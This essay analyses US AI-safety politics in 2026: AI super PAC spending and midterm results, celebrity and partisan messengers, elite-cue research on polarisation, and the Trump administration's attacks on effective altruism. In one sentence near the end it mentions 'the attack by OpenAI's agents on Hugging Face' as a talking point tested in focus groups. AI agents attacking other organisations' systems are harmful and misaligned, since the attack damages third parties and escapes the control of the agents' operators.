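Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", a remark that also appears in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He is not a neutral judge, but the national press did cover the race largely as a fight between AI companies. Voters' priorities are weaker evidence for his claim. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th out of 39. Most of that rise can't have come directly from advertisements in one Manhattan district.

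Bores remained influential after his defeat. In September he launched Who Decides, a non-profit that had already raised $10 million and aims to help Democratic groups agree on an AI agenda. He told Gioino that he had heard from seven major presidential candidates since the primary and from 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The members of Congress probably contacted him more because of Coxon's resignation than because of the super PACs. Still, legislators who saw Bores lose a race and then advise presidential candidates might not be very frightened by his example.

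### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. By the next morning, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which AI or crypto groups had spent money, and the groups' side had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups had spent more than $64 million of the losing money in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Senate seat in 2024 and now won another. White argues that lawmakers have much less reason to fear Fairshake as a result.

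The table separates AI money from crypto money, using White's figures for races called by then.

| Race | AI money | Main spender | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Public First | Lost |
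| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
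| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Public First | Evans lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in the primary | You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Public First | Won |

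The AI money in these races totaled about $7.6 million on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. More than half of the losing money was spent in South Carolina, where Stan puts the figure slightly higher, at $4.8 million. Graham's opponent there, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". The tally slightly understates what the primary spending achieved, since Marques and Buckhout won the primaries that the money was for.

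### Why the effect of the money is hard to infer

Groups that want stronger regulation did better in these races than Leading the Future, but party explains the difference at least as well as AI does. Apart from Ricketts, every success came from helping a Democrat or opposing a Republican in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Public First's spending on a Republican in Alabama did no better than Leading the Future's in South Carolina. Elon Musk's choice in Texas also lost, as did the billionaire candidates Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026).

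A landslide can hide the effect of election money. Suppose a Republican would win by three points in an ordinary year, but the national mood moves the margin six points towards the Democrats and advertisements move it two points back. She loses by one point instead of three. The advertisements worked, but anyone counting only wins and losses would record them as a failure.

Safe seats can make election spending look more effective than it is. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. If each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its money, about 25 would have been expected to win anyway. Kovacevich says that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election,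 mostly in safe seats, and only 5% of the two networks' direct spending across the whole campaign went to contested general election races, by Sledge's count.

Spending on a candidate who is sure to win may still buy gratitude or access. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and thinks it also improves a group's record of wins. The advertisements often don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on one that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Voters who chose Gober were not giving an opinion on AI regulation, but he presumably knows who paid for the advertisement.

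Other politicians' actions are the main test of deterrence, and they suggest that Leading the Future did not deter support for AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, kept campaigning for an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He also criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate race, which he won. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence three weeks before he won the Senate race in Michigan. Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

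These politicians may have spoken up because safety donors stood ready to help them, but the AI accidents of 2026 and public anger about data centres gave them good reasons to do so anyway. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. The evidence also leaves out politicians who decided to say nothing. A better test would compare legislators with similar views and districts, and check whether those who could expect an attack were slower to sponsor AI bills before the accidents changed the political mood.

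Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said beforehand that the election would test whether candidates who took the industry's money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would see the money as a central reason. Such candidates did lose, but nobody has shown that the money caused their defeats. For her purpose, it may be enough that people believe it did. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said an AI super PAC's support would make them less likely to back a candidate. People often overstate such reactions in polls, and the finding could also apply to safety groups' super PACs. A candidate who believes the finding will still hesitate to accept help from either side.

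### The case for coalitions and the case against both sides' money

Leading the Future defends its spending as a way to get a law passed. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, and the group told Curi that anyone serious about safety and AI's benefits should be "building a broad coalition for action". By October, it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Some Democrats complain that Guardrails Alliance, by opposing members of their party, could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate.

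The need for 60 votes is a sound reason to seek votes from both parties, and Public First also supports candidates in both. But that reason applies to a strict bill as much as to a weak one, and it doesn't justify attacking Bores, whose law had the backing of 55 organisations. The networks are also closer on the central dispute than they appear in their advertisements. Carson told CNBC that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach. The networks disagree mainly about how much protection a federal law must contain before it replaces the states' rules. Whether giving to candidates could tie AI safety to one party is a separate problem.

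The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on political money, objects to both camps. It argues that a few companies and executives with a financial stake in AI are drowning out ordinary Americans. Its total of more than $180 million includes gifts from Anthropic and from Leading the Future's donors. It describes this money as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates, but that is too simple for Anthropic's gifts because they were restricted. The November results also suggest that the public was far from drowned out.

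The objection still holds despite both points, because it concerns who can afford to take part, not who wins. Safety donors can fairly reply that if they alone had stopped giving, Bores would have faced $8 million of attacks with much less help. That justifies a response to Leading the Future, but voters still hear mostly from two groups of wealthy people. A politician who relies on one group for protection also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Lasher refused to take cues from either company, but this was easier with $10 million of support from Bloomberg.

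The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. In the meantime it asks for better disclosure, which would be useful even to people who accept large donations. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis. In a complaint filed in May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that this unlawfully hid which consultants and advertisers the network was paying. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. In late October the Federal Election Commission had too few members to rule on the complaint.

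## Should a prominent public figure lead?

A famous supporter can get AI safety into the news without paid advertising and without leaving politicians indebted to a super PAC. The Future of Life Institute has already gained the support of a prince, a friar and a film actor, and in September 2026 a former president took up the subject. Whether such people help depends partly on their role and largely on who already dislikes them.

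### Leaders, spokespeople and endorsers

A leader decides what a group demands and when it will compromise. A spokesperson explains those decisions in public, and an endorser only publicly supports a statement or a bill. Max Tegmark led the Future of Life Institute when it called for a pause, John Sherman briefly spoke for the Center for AI Safety, and Prince Harry endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

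Groups can end some of these relationships much more easily than others. The Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman quickly, and an organiser can take an endorser's name off a web page in minutes. But a founder with a board seat may stay as long as he likes. Bernie Sanders, a serving politician, runs his own campaign on AI, and no safety group can tell him to soften it.

Outsiders seldom know who makes the decisions, so someone who appears in half the news stories about a subject will look like its leader, whatever his formal role. Al Gore ran no climate agency when his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, but many television viewers identified the climate movement with him. An organisation can therefore limit a famous supporter's authority and still be unable to limit his prominence.

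### The case for a prominent leader

Supporters' argument for a prominent leader depends on three claims, all of which must be true: attention is scarce, fame attracts it, and attention eventually leads to policy.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few voters rank the subject near the top of their concerns. In a national survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. A commenter on Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), an essay about electing a president who worries about AI, cites polling in which 51% of voters saw no difference between the parties on AI or did not care. That share was around 20% for immigration,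 crime, abortion and the environment.

Those numbers can also support the opposite conclusion, because if half the electorate does not connect AI with either party, legislators from both can still sponsor the same bill. A leader who made AI as prominent as immigration might also make it as divisive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula describe this as a trade-off between salience and politicisation, and urge activists to weigh it before seeking more attention.

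Fame clearly attracts attention. According to The Conversation's *Al Gore Q&A*, Gore's film took $24 million in the United States and $26 million abroad, won two Oscars and became part of school science courses around the world. The film was largely a slide show, and an unknown lecturer with the same slides would probably not have done as well.

The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied how Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama affected votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They used sales of her magazine and of the books she recommended to estimate how strong her following was in each county, then compared the counties' votes. They concluded that she had brought Obama about a million extra votes, with a margin of error running from roughly 420,000 to 1.6 million. Turnout and donations to Obama also rose where she had more followers. The sales figures did not predict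 his results in earlier elections, so her readers had probably not favoured him all along.

This is good evidence that a celebrity can move people, but the setting was unusually favorable to her. Only Democrats and sympathetic independents were deciding, so few people who might have been put off by her advice had a vote. The candidates also agreed on most issues, which left voters free to choose on other grounds. A senator from Alabama who is considering an AI bill hears from a very different public. Fame is also not always necessary to get attention, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed.

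The weakest of the three claims is that attention becomes policy. Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that extinction warnings fail to mobilise the public because of three habits of mind: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect the warnings to their own lives. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. A celebrity who repeats the extinction warning may reach more people, but they will still have the habits that make it ineffective.

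Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* attributes the scale of the Inflation Reduction Act, which committed hundreds of billions of dollars or more, to decades of effort to make climate change a prominent issue. The essay gives much of the credit for the act's details to organisations that had spent years working on policy and building relationships with legislators. Democrats in Congress passed the act alone in 2022, sixteen years after Gore's film, using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Three years later, a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits. A law setting safety standards for AI would probably not qualify for that procedure, which applies only to taxes and spending.

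Herd offers a version of the case that depends less on Congress. Herd argues that advocates should help nominate a presidential candidate, in either party, who sincerely fears AI, because such a president could slow its development and force companies to adopt safety measures. Herd expects candidates to talk cautiously about AI in the general election anyway, so voters need to use the primaries to choose someone who means it. This version avoids the objection that fame only produces publicity, because a president can also make policy.

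One reader replied that every successful politician has met countless groups convinced that their issue matters most, and has learned to ignore them. Herd answers that AI need not become the top issue. If it mattered as much to voters as immigration does, candidates would say different things and hire different advisers, and might come to believe what they were saying. That is plausible but would take years, and presidents can quickly undo their predecessors' orders, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

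### Party cues

Most voters have never studied AI policy and have no reason to. Signals from known leaders help people form opinions on such subjects, and political scientists call these signals "elite cues." The main argument against a prominent leader is that most belong to a party, and supporters of the other party take the cue as a reason to disagree.

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson asked Americans during the 2008 presidential campaign about immigration and foreclosure policies that both Barack Obama and John McCain supported. He randomly divided respondents into three groups. One read only a description of the policy, another also read that Obama supported it, and the third also read that McCain did. Since the policy was the same, any difference between the groups had to come from the candidate's name.

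*Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, American Journal of Political Science, 2014), a summary for a general audience, reports an experiment in which Obama's support for a policy did not persuade Democrats and McCain's did not persuade Republicans. But Republicans were more likely to oppose a policy if they read that Obama backed it, and Democrats reacted to McCain in the same way. Advocates who recruit a partisan leader usually accept losing some support in the other party because they expect to gain support in the leader's own party, but this experiment found no such gain.

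Nicholson may have found no gain in support among a leader's own side because partisans had already settled on their party's view. By autumn 2008, they had heard months of argument about immigration and foreclosures. *Unbalanced* reviews research in which people followed their own leaders, especially on new and complicated subjects. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many Republican leaders played down the virus and then reversed themselves, and Republican voters moved with them. AI regulation is newer to most voters than immigration was, so a trusted leader might persuade more of his own side than leaders did in Nicholson's study.

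Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when party elites are far apart, people rely more on party endorsements and less on the substance of an argument, and become more confident in the opinions they form this way. A partisan endorsement of AI safety would therefore do less damage while politicians within each party still disagree, as they did for most of 2026, than after each party has settled on a position.

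Evidence about AI policy itself is thinner. Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, polled voters in late 2025 on a bill to stop states from regulating AI. When the question named no politician, 57% of Democrats sided against the bill (Demand Progress, 2025). The pollsters then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were its main proposers, and 70% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. Some of the 13-point difference may be a reaction to Trump, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of his name because the same people answered both questions, and the second was about what leaders should do rather than respondents' own views.

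Republican opinion on the same proposal fits Nicholson's other result. Trump had pressed Congress to override state AI laws, if necessary as part of a defence bill. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, reported in American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), found that 43% of Trump's supporters opposed including the measure in the bill and 25% supported it. Some of them may not have known his position. Even so, the country's most prominent politician had not persuaded his own voters on a subject new to most of them.

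The Washington Times (2026) reports a clearer change in opinions of AI companies. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had similar views of these companies. Two years later, Republicans had warmed to them, while almost no Democrats still viewed them favourably. The newspaper connects the change with an administration that promotes AI, which would mean Democrats were reacting against Trump as the messenger. The companies also changed in those years, so their conduct is another possible cause. The division has not yet spread to regulation, which majorities of both parties support.

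Calling a messenger biased can make it less persuasive, even when the messenger is a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message describing the chatbot as biased against their side, and ChatGPT then persuaded them less than it persuaded a neutral control group. The subject was economics, but the finding should worry anyone planning to have a well-known Democrat or Republican explain AI risk, because an opponent can weaken the explanation by mentioning the person's party instead of answering the argument.

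Elite cues influence some opinions more than others. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives' doubts about global warming depended heavily on what political leaders and the news told them, while their doubts about evolution did not. This is probably because churches and families had shaped beliefs about evolution long before politicians mentioned it. AI in 2026 seems more like climate change in the 1990s, a technical subject on which few people inherited a view. But many people now use AI agents at work, and that experience may anchor their opinions about AI more firmly than temperature readings could anchor opinions about climate change.

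### What Al Gore did to climate opinion

Critics of celebrity leadership cite Gore more than anyone else. The research behind the comparison is substantial, but it shows less about Gore himself than people often suppose.

Republicans and Democrats began to diverge over climate change around 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Gallup found that the gap between the parties in the share who worried about it a great deal grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The usual explanation is that conservative think tanks and the fossil fuel industry spread doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters were also reacting against Democrats.

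Researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, with quarterly figures from 2001 to 2014 and annual figures back to 1986. They used software to count the messages from each party in news coverage, and found that messages from Democratic politicians tended to come before rises in scepticism among Republicans. To test whether the messages could cause the change, they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views.

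The content of the coverage supports their argument. From the 1990s onwards, between 90% and 100% of the Democratic messages they counted favoured climate science or action. Republican messages were rarer and vaguer, and under George W. Bush fewer than a fifth of them cast doubt on the science. Republican voters who followed the news would have learned much more about the Democrats' position than about their own party's.

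Gore supplied a large share of those Democratic messages when public interest was at its peak. The figures below come from *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, another article by Stecula and Merkley, published in The Conversation.

| News source | Climate stories featuring Gore, 2006 | Climate stories featuring Gore, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| ABC, CBS and NBC | 16% | 23% |
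| Leading newspapers | 13% | 17% |

About 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of Al Gore when *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, according to Gallup. Stecula and Merkley conclude that his message "likely played a role" in turning Republicans against climate action. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the parties had started to separate years before the film and the experiment tested Democratic politicians in general. We also can't know whether another Democrat would have taken Gore's place in the coverage. In *Al Gore's Inconvenient Sequel could just make climate rift worse* (2017), Adam Corner, a specialist in climate communication, says it would go too far to claim that Gore caused the polarisation, but that he acted as a lightning rod for it, which seems about right.

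According to the table, Fox News, whose viewers were the most likely to dislike Gore, also featured him in more than twice as large a share of its climate stories as the other television networks did. It featured Senator Jim Inhofe, the leading Republican sceptic, in none of its climate stories in 2006 and 1% in 2007. News editors who oppose a cause can repeatedly feature the advocate their audience likes least, largely regardless of what that advocate decides to do. Even if AI safety groups declined to appoint a prominent leader, a hostile channel could still present someone as the leader of their cause.

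AI safety advocates have some advantages that climate campaigners lacked. Second Thoughts points out that many people who build AI acknowledge its dangers, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for most of the climate movement's history. AI safety measures would also cost very little compared with rebuilding the energy system. Conservatives who resisted climate policy partly because of energy prices have less reason to resist a safety test that a handful of very large companies would pay for. The main disadvantage is that AI may leave much less time to repair a political split, and Americans have still not recovered from two decades of polarising over climate change.

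### Disgrace and changes of mind

A movement that depends on one person can be harmed by that person's conduct. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud embarrassed people in the movement who had never met him. A leader's priorities can also change. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and launched his own AI company that year, which made it easy for critics to dismiss the letter as a competitor's tactic.

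Spreading the risk among many people, as is usually advised, makes it more likely that a movement will suffer at least one scandal. If each prominent figure had a hypothetical 5% chance of a scandal per year, a movement with one leader would have a 40% chance of losing him to scandal over ten years. A movement with ten spokespeople would almost certainly suffer at least one scandal in that time, and should expect about four. Each scandal does less harm if the public treats the other nine people as separate, but ten spokespeople are worse than one if opponents can persuade the public that every scandal discredits the whole movement.

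Advocates can also be more persuasive when they have changed their minds. *Unbalanced* describes a 2019 study of Mark Lynas, an activist who campaigned against genetically modified crops and later defended them. People who saw his original argument and then his reversal became more favourable to the crops than people who saw only the science. Scientists and engineers who leave AI companies and then warn about AI have made a similar change. Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton both gave up positions inside the industry, so listeners have less reason to think they always disliked technology. But a well-known safety advocate who decided the fears were exaggerated would probably be just as persuasive.

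### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 70% of voters in each of two equally large parties support an AI safety bill before any prominent figure speaks about it. A leader of one party then endorses the bill, and support rises to 80% in that party but falls to 50% in the other.

Average public support for the bill drops by only 5 points, to 65%, but support in the less favourable party drops by 20 points. Since early 2010, neither party has held the 60 Senate seats it would need to pass most bills alone, so the sponsors need votes from senators whose own voters are now evenly divided.

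The table adds two variations. One removes the gain in the leader's own party, as Nicholson's results suggest. The other applies the invented changes to a real AI Policy Institute poll from June 2026. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in that poll supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

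| Case | Leader's party | Other party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Invented example, after | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| The same loss, with no gain in the leader's party | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| June 2026 poll, before | 76% (Democrats) | 64% (Republicans) | 70% |
| June 2026 poll, with the invented changes after a Democrat's endorsement | 86% | 44% | 65% |

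How much this matters depends on how voters' opinions turn into senators' votes. In a Senate with 50 members from each party, if each party's senators split as its voters do, the bill in the original example would get 70 votes before the endorsement and 65 afterwards, and would pass either way. If senators instead supported a bill only when at least 60% of their own party's voters did, all 100 would vote for it before the endorsement and only 50 afterwards. The second assumption is cruder, but it may be more accurate for senators who worry more about a primary challenge than the general election.

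Supporters of a prominent leader can object that the example starts too late, with a bill that is already under consideration. Most obscure bills never get a vote. Suppose a bill has a 5% chance of reaching the floor and a 60% chance of passing if it gets there, or 3% overall. Now suppose a famous Democrat takes it up, which raises the chance of a vote to 30% but lowers the chance of passing that vote to 20%. The overall chance doubles to 6%, even though the endorsement has driven away most of the bill's Republican supporters.

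The objection weakens as the subject becomes better known. If the bill already has a 40% chance of a vote, its overall chance of passing is 24%. A leader who guaranteed a vote but, as before, reduced the chance of passage to 20% would leave the bill slightly worse off. A partisan leader was therefore a better choice in 2022, when few members of Congress had thought about AI safety, than in the autumn of 2026, when they were already writing bills about it.

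### Obama, Sanders and the others

Obama spoke about AI twice within about a week in September 2026. At an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, he said his party should campaign on AI, with plans for safety and protecting children, and concrete answers on job losses. His office released the transcript, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Obama publicly asked "our leaders in Washington" for laws on safety, jobs and children, and for measures to spread AI's benefits widely. Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) adds that he had followed AI for more than a decade and thought its potential impact was "not overhyped".

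The public statement named no party and could almost have come from a Republican. The remarks at the event were riskier because they invited Democrats to treat AI safety as their issue. They may have been more useful, though, since a former president has far more influence over his own party's candidates than over the other party's voters. If the transcript had stayed private, he could have persuaded Democrats without giving Republicans anything to react against.

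At least one conservative commentator did react. Welborn (2026), in *Hmmm* on the website HotAir, quoted a news report on the statement and added that AI was "precisely the sort of things Democrats would want to establish control over". The comment is about Democrats' motives and does not address the safety argument. One example proves little, but Nicholson's experiment makes a wider reaction of this kind likely, especially as Obama was one of the two politicians he tested. However, Obama was a candidate then, and some Republicans may mind him less now that he has been out of office for almost ten years.

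Polls taken before and after Obama's public statement would not show whether it moved opinion, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal of the warnings all came in the same few days, and any of them could have done so. Trump was already blaming unnamed "negative forces" the day before the statement, so Obama did not start the party dispute.

Obama's intervention also shows how much an endorser can affect priorities. In both sets of remarks, he raised safety as one of several subjects, along with children and jobs, which the September letter to Senate leaders treated as secondary or left out. The groups behind the letter had no say in his list. If Democratic candidates adopt it, jobs may become a larger part of the debate than safety groups planned, which trade unions would welcome.

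Sanders has gone much further than Obama, and he has a vote in the Senate. His calls for a forced pause give the strictest position a national platform, and may make audits and tests look moderate by comparison. But Republicans may come to see those milder measures as first steps towards a pause. Sanders also can't assume that the rest of the left will follow him. A reader commenting on Herd's essay notes that Sanders's ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a sweeping halt to data centre construction while describing AI as a bubble. Two politicians can support overlapping restrictions for opposite reasons, and the one who thinks AI is a bubble will no longer want them if it turns out to be as powerful as its makers expect.

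Steve Bannon helps the movement by reaching people on the right who would ignore Sanders. Nicholson's evidence suggests that he would repel Democrats as the cause's main advocate, so he is more useful as one signatory among many. Senator Marsha Blackburn has tried to appeal more directly to the president's supporters. The initials of her AI proposal spell TRUMP AMERICA AI, as the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) notes. If Nicholson's results hold, the name will win over few Republicans and give Democrats a reason to vote no.

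Religious leaders look more promising, because many people in both parties respect them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared statements about AI and found that voters agreed more strongly with those of Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with one from Marc Andreessen, the investor who helps fund Leading the Future. The comparison does not show how much the Pope's authority added, because he and Andreessen said different things. Voters might have agreed just as strongly with a stranger who expressed the Pope's view. To test this, a researcher would have to attribute the same sentence to each of them. The institute also favours regulation, which gave it a reason to choose statements that would make its side look good.

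Prince Harry drew press coverage to the 2025 statement, and because he is not an American party politician, he is less likely to provoke the reaction that Nicholson measured. But he has no special knowledge of AI, and newspapers that mention him first may leave little room for the scientists who also signed. Garthwaite and Moore's study of Winfrey is only mildly encouraging, because she had spent two decades giving her audience advice that many of them followed, and few celebrities have that kind of relationship with the public.

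Scientists such as Hinton know the subject and have no obvious party affiliation. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examined early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and surveyed 129 state legislative offices. It found that legislators from both parties deferred to experts they considered neutral, and that credible academics helped keep cross-party support. Advocates associated with one side, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, could provoke opposition. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and all of this happened before ChatGPT, when lobbyists paid less attention. The study also found that opportunities for cooperation shrank as AI became linked to issues that already divided the parties.

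News coverage of climate change suggests that scientists have limited power to keep a subject out of party politics. Scientists and other experts appeared in the great majority of climate stories throughout the period that Merkley and Stecula studied, but politicians, who featured in roughly 25% of the coverage when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, featured in more than half of it by 2014. The scientists had not become partisan, but more of the coverage included people who were. Hinton can likewise stay neutral himself, but he can't stop Sanders or Trump from speaking about AI.

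### One leader, a pair or many local messengers

The obvious way to avoid a partisan signal is to have one leader from each party. *Unbalanced* recommends something close to this, on the grounds that opinion is less likely to polarise when both parties' leaders say the same thing. It also cites an experiment in which Republican politicians who accepted climate science reduced denial among Republicans.

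If partisans ignore their own leader and react against the opposing one, as Nicholson's findings suggest, a joint endorsement might put off some voters on both sides. But he showed each respondent only one name, and a person who sees both may conclude that there is nothing to fight about. This is worth testing before a group builds a campaign on famous opposites such as Bannon and Susan Rice, who both signed the 2025 statement.

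Pairing figures from opposing parties also has practical problems. In 2008 Gore's climate organisation paid for an advertisement in which Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, agreed that the country should act on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich disowned it. The partner whose party is more hostile to the cause suffers the most political damage from appearing and has the strongest reason to withdraw. A news editor who wanted to discredit a joint statement by Sanders and Hawley could also show only Sanders to conservative audiences and only Hawley to progressive ones.

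Local messengers, such as a Republican mayor, a pastor or the head of a union branch, are harder to turn into symbols because people nearby already trust them and most of the country has no opinion of them. Surveys cited in *Unbalanced* found that state and local officials of both parties agreed on climate change far more than national politicians did, and Merkley and Stecula suggest building on that agreement.

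*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose between the surveys, but Republican officials consistently supported government regulation less than Democratic officials. The two groups were much closer in what they expected AI to do. A Republican county commissioner may therefore be an excellent choice to explain how an AI-assisted cyberattack affected the county's computers, but be reluctant to call for federal AI licences.

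Local campaigns also need a message that works regardless of who delivers it. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to statements about AI as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the result needs further testing, but it agrees with what Trippenbach and colleagues found about messages close to people's own lives.

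| Arrangement | Attention | Likely reaction from the other party | If someone leaves or falls into disgrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partisan leader | High and immediate | Strong, on the evidence of Nicholson and of Merkley and Stecula | The movement loses its public face |
| One leader from each party | High if news outlets show both | Probably weaker, but little tested | The remaining partner looks partisan |
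| A scientist or religious leader | Moderate to high | Weak until politicians dominate the coverage | Serious, since such people are hard to replace |
| Many local messengers | Low at first, and slow to build | Weak where they speak to their own side | Usually minor, unless opponents make it national |

A national group needs a lot of time to find and brief local messengers, and some of them will drop the parts of the message they dislike. Even a thousand of them, each reaching 2,000 people, would together reach only two million, a small fraction of the audience that a former president can reach in a day. This makes them a poor choice for a group trying to get an unknown danger noticed. They are more useful for a bill that already has a hearing and is ten votes short, because the few senators who can supply those votes answer to their own voters, and a pastor in the right state may matter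 more to them than Obama does.

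## When one party takes over the cause

A safety bill needs votes from senators who answer to voters who mostly support one party or the other. Safety groups therefore worry that one party will adopt their cause and the other will turn against it. This worry combines several concerns, the most serious of which is partisan capture, in which a movement starts to choose its demands and allies to suit a party's needs.

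A subject becomes more salient when more people care about it, and it polarises when the gap between the parties' supporters grows. In ordinary party competition, candidates on each side claim they would handle it better. All three could happen to AI without any safety group changing its demands. Suppose Democrats campaign on AI and win, and the groups then ask the new Congress for the same audits as before. Neither party has captured the groups. Suppose instead that Democratic leaders ask the groups to hold back a bill until after the next election so that Republicans can't share the credit, and the groups agree. The party has then captured them, even if polls show no gap between the parties' voters.

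Outsiders rarely hear such requests, so they have to look for other signs. Gaps between the parties' voters and between their legislators' votes are the easiest to measure. These gaps indicate polarisation, which makes capture more likely because a group with friends in only one party can't credibly threaten to support the other. Another sign is that most of a movement's staff and donors come from one side. This makes the movement vulnerable, although a charity staffed mostly by Democrats can still run an excellent malaria programme. The most telling sign is a demand that has nothing to do with AI. A safety group that started campaigning on abortion or immigration would be serving a party's programme, because its own purpose doesn't require either.

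### The campaign against effective altruism

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Trump also compared fears of AI with "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, report that in another post he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. These comparisons grouped the people warning about AI with his old enemies, which gave his supporters a reason to reject the warnings without considering the evidence.

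Trump's officials soon began to blame effective altruism for the push for AI safety. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told Fox News that the ideology behind the push was "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

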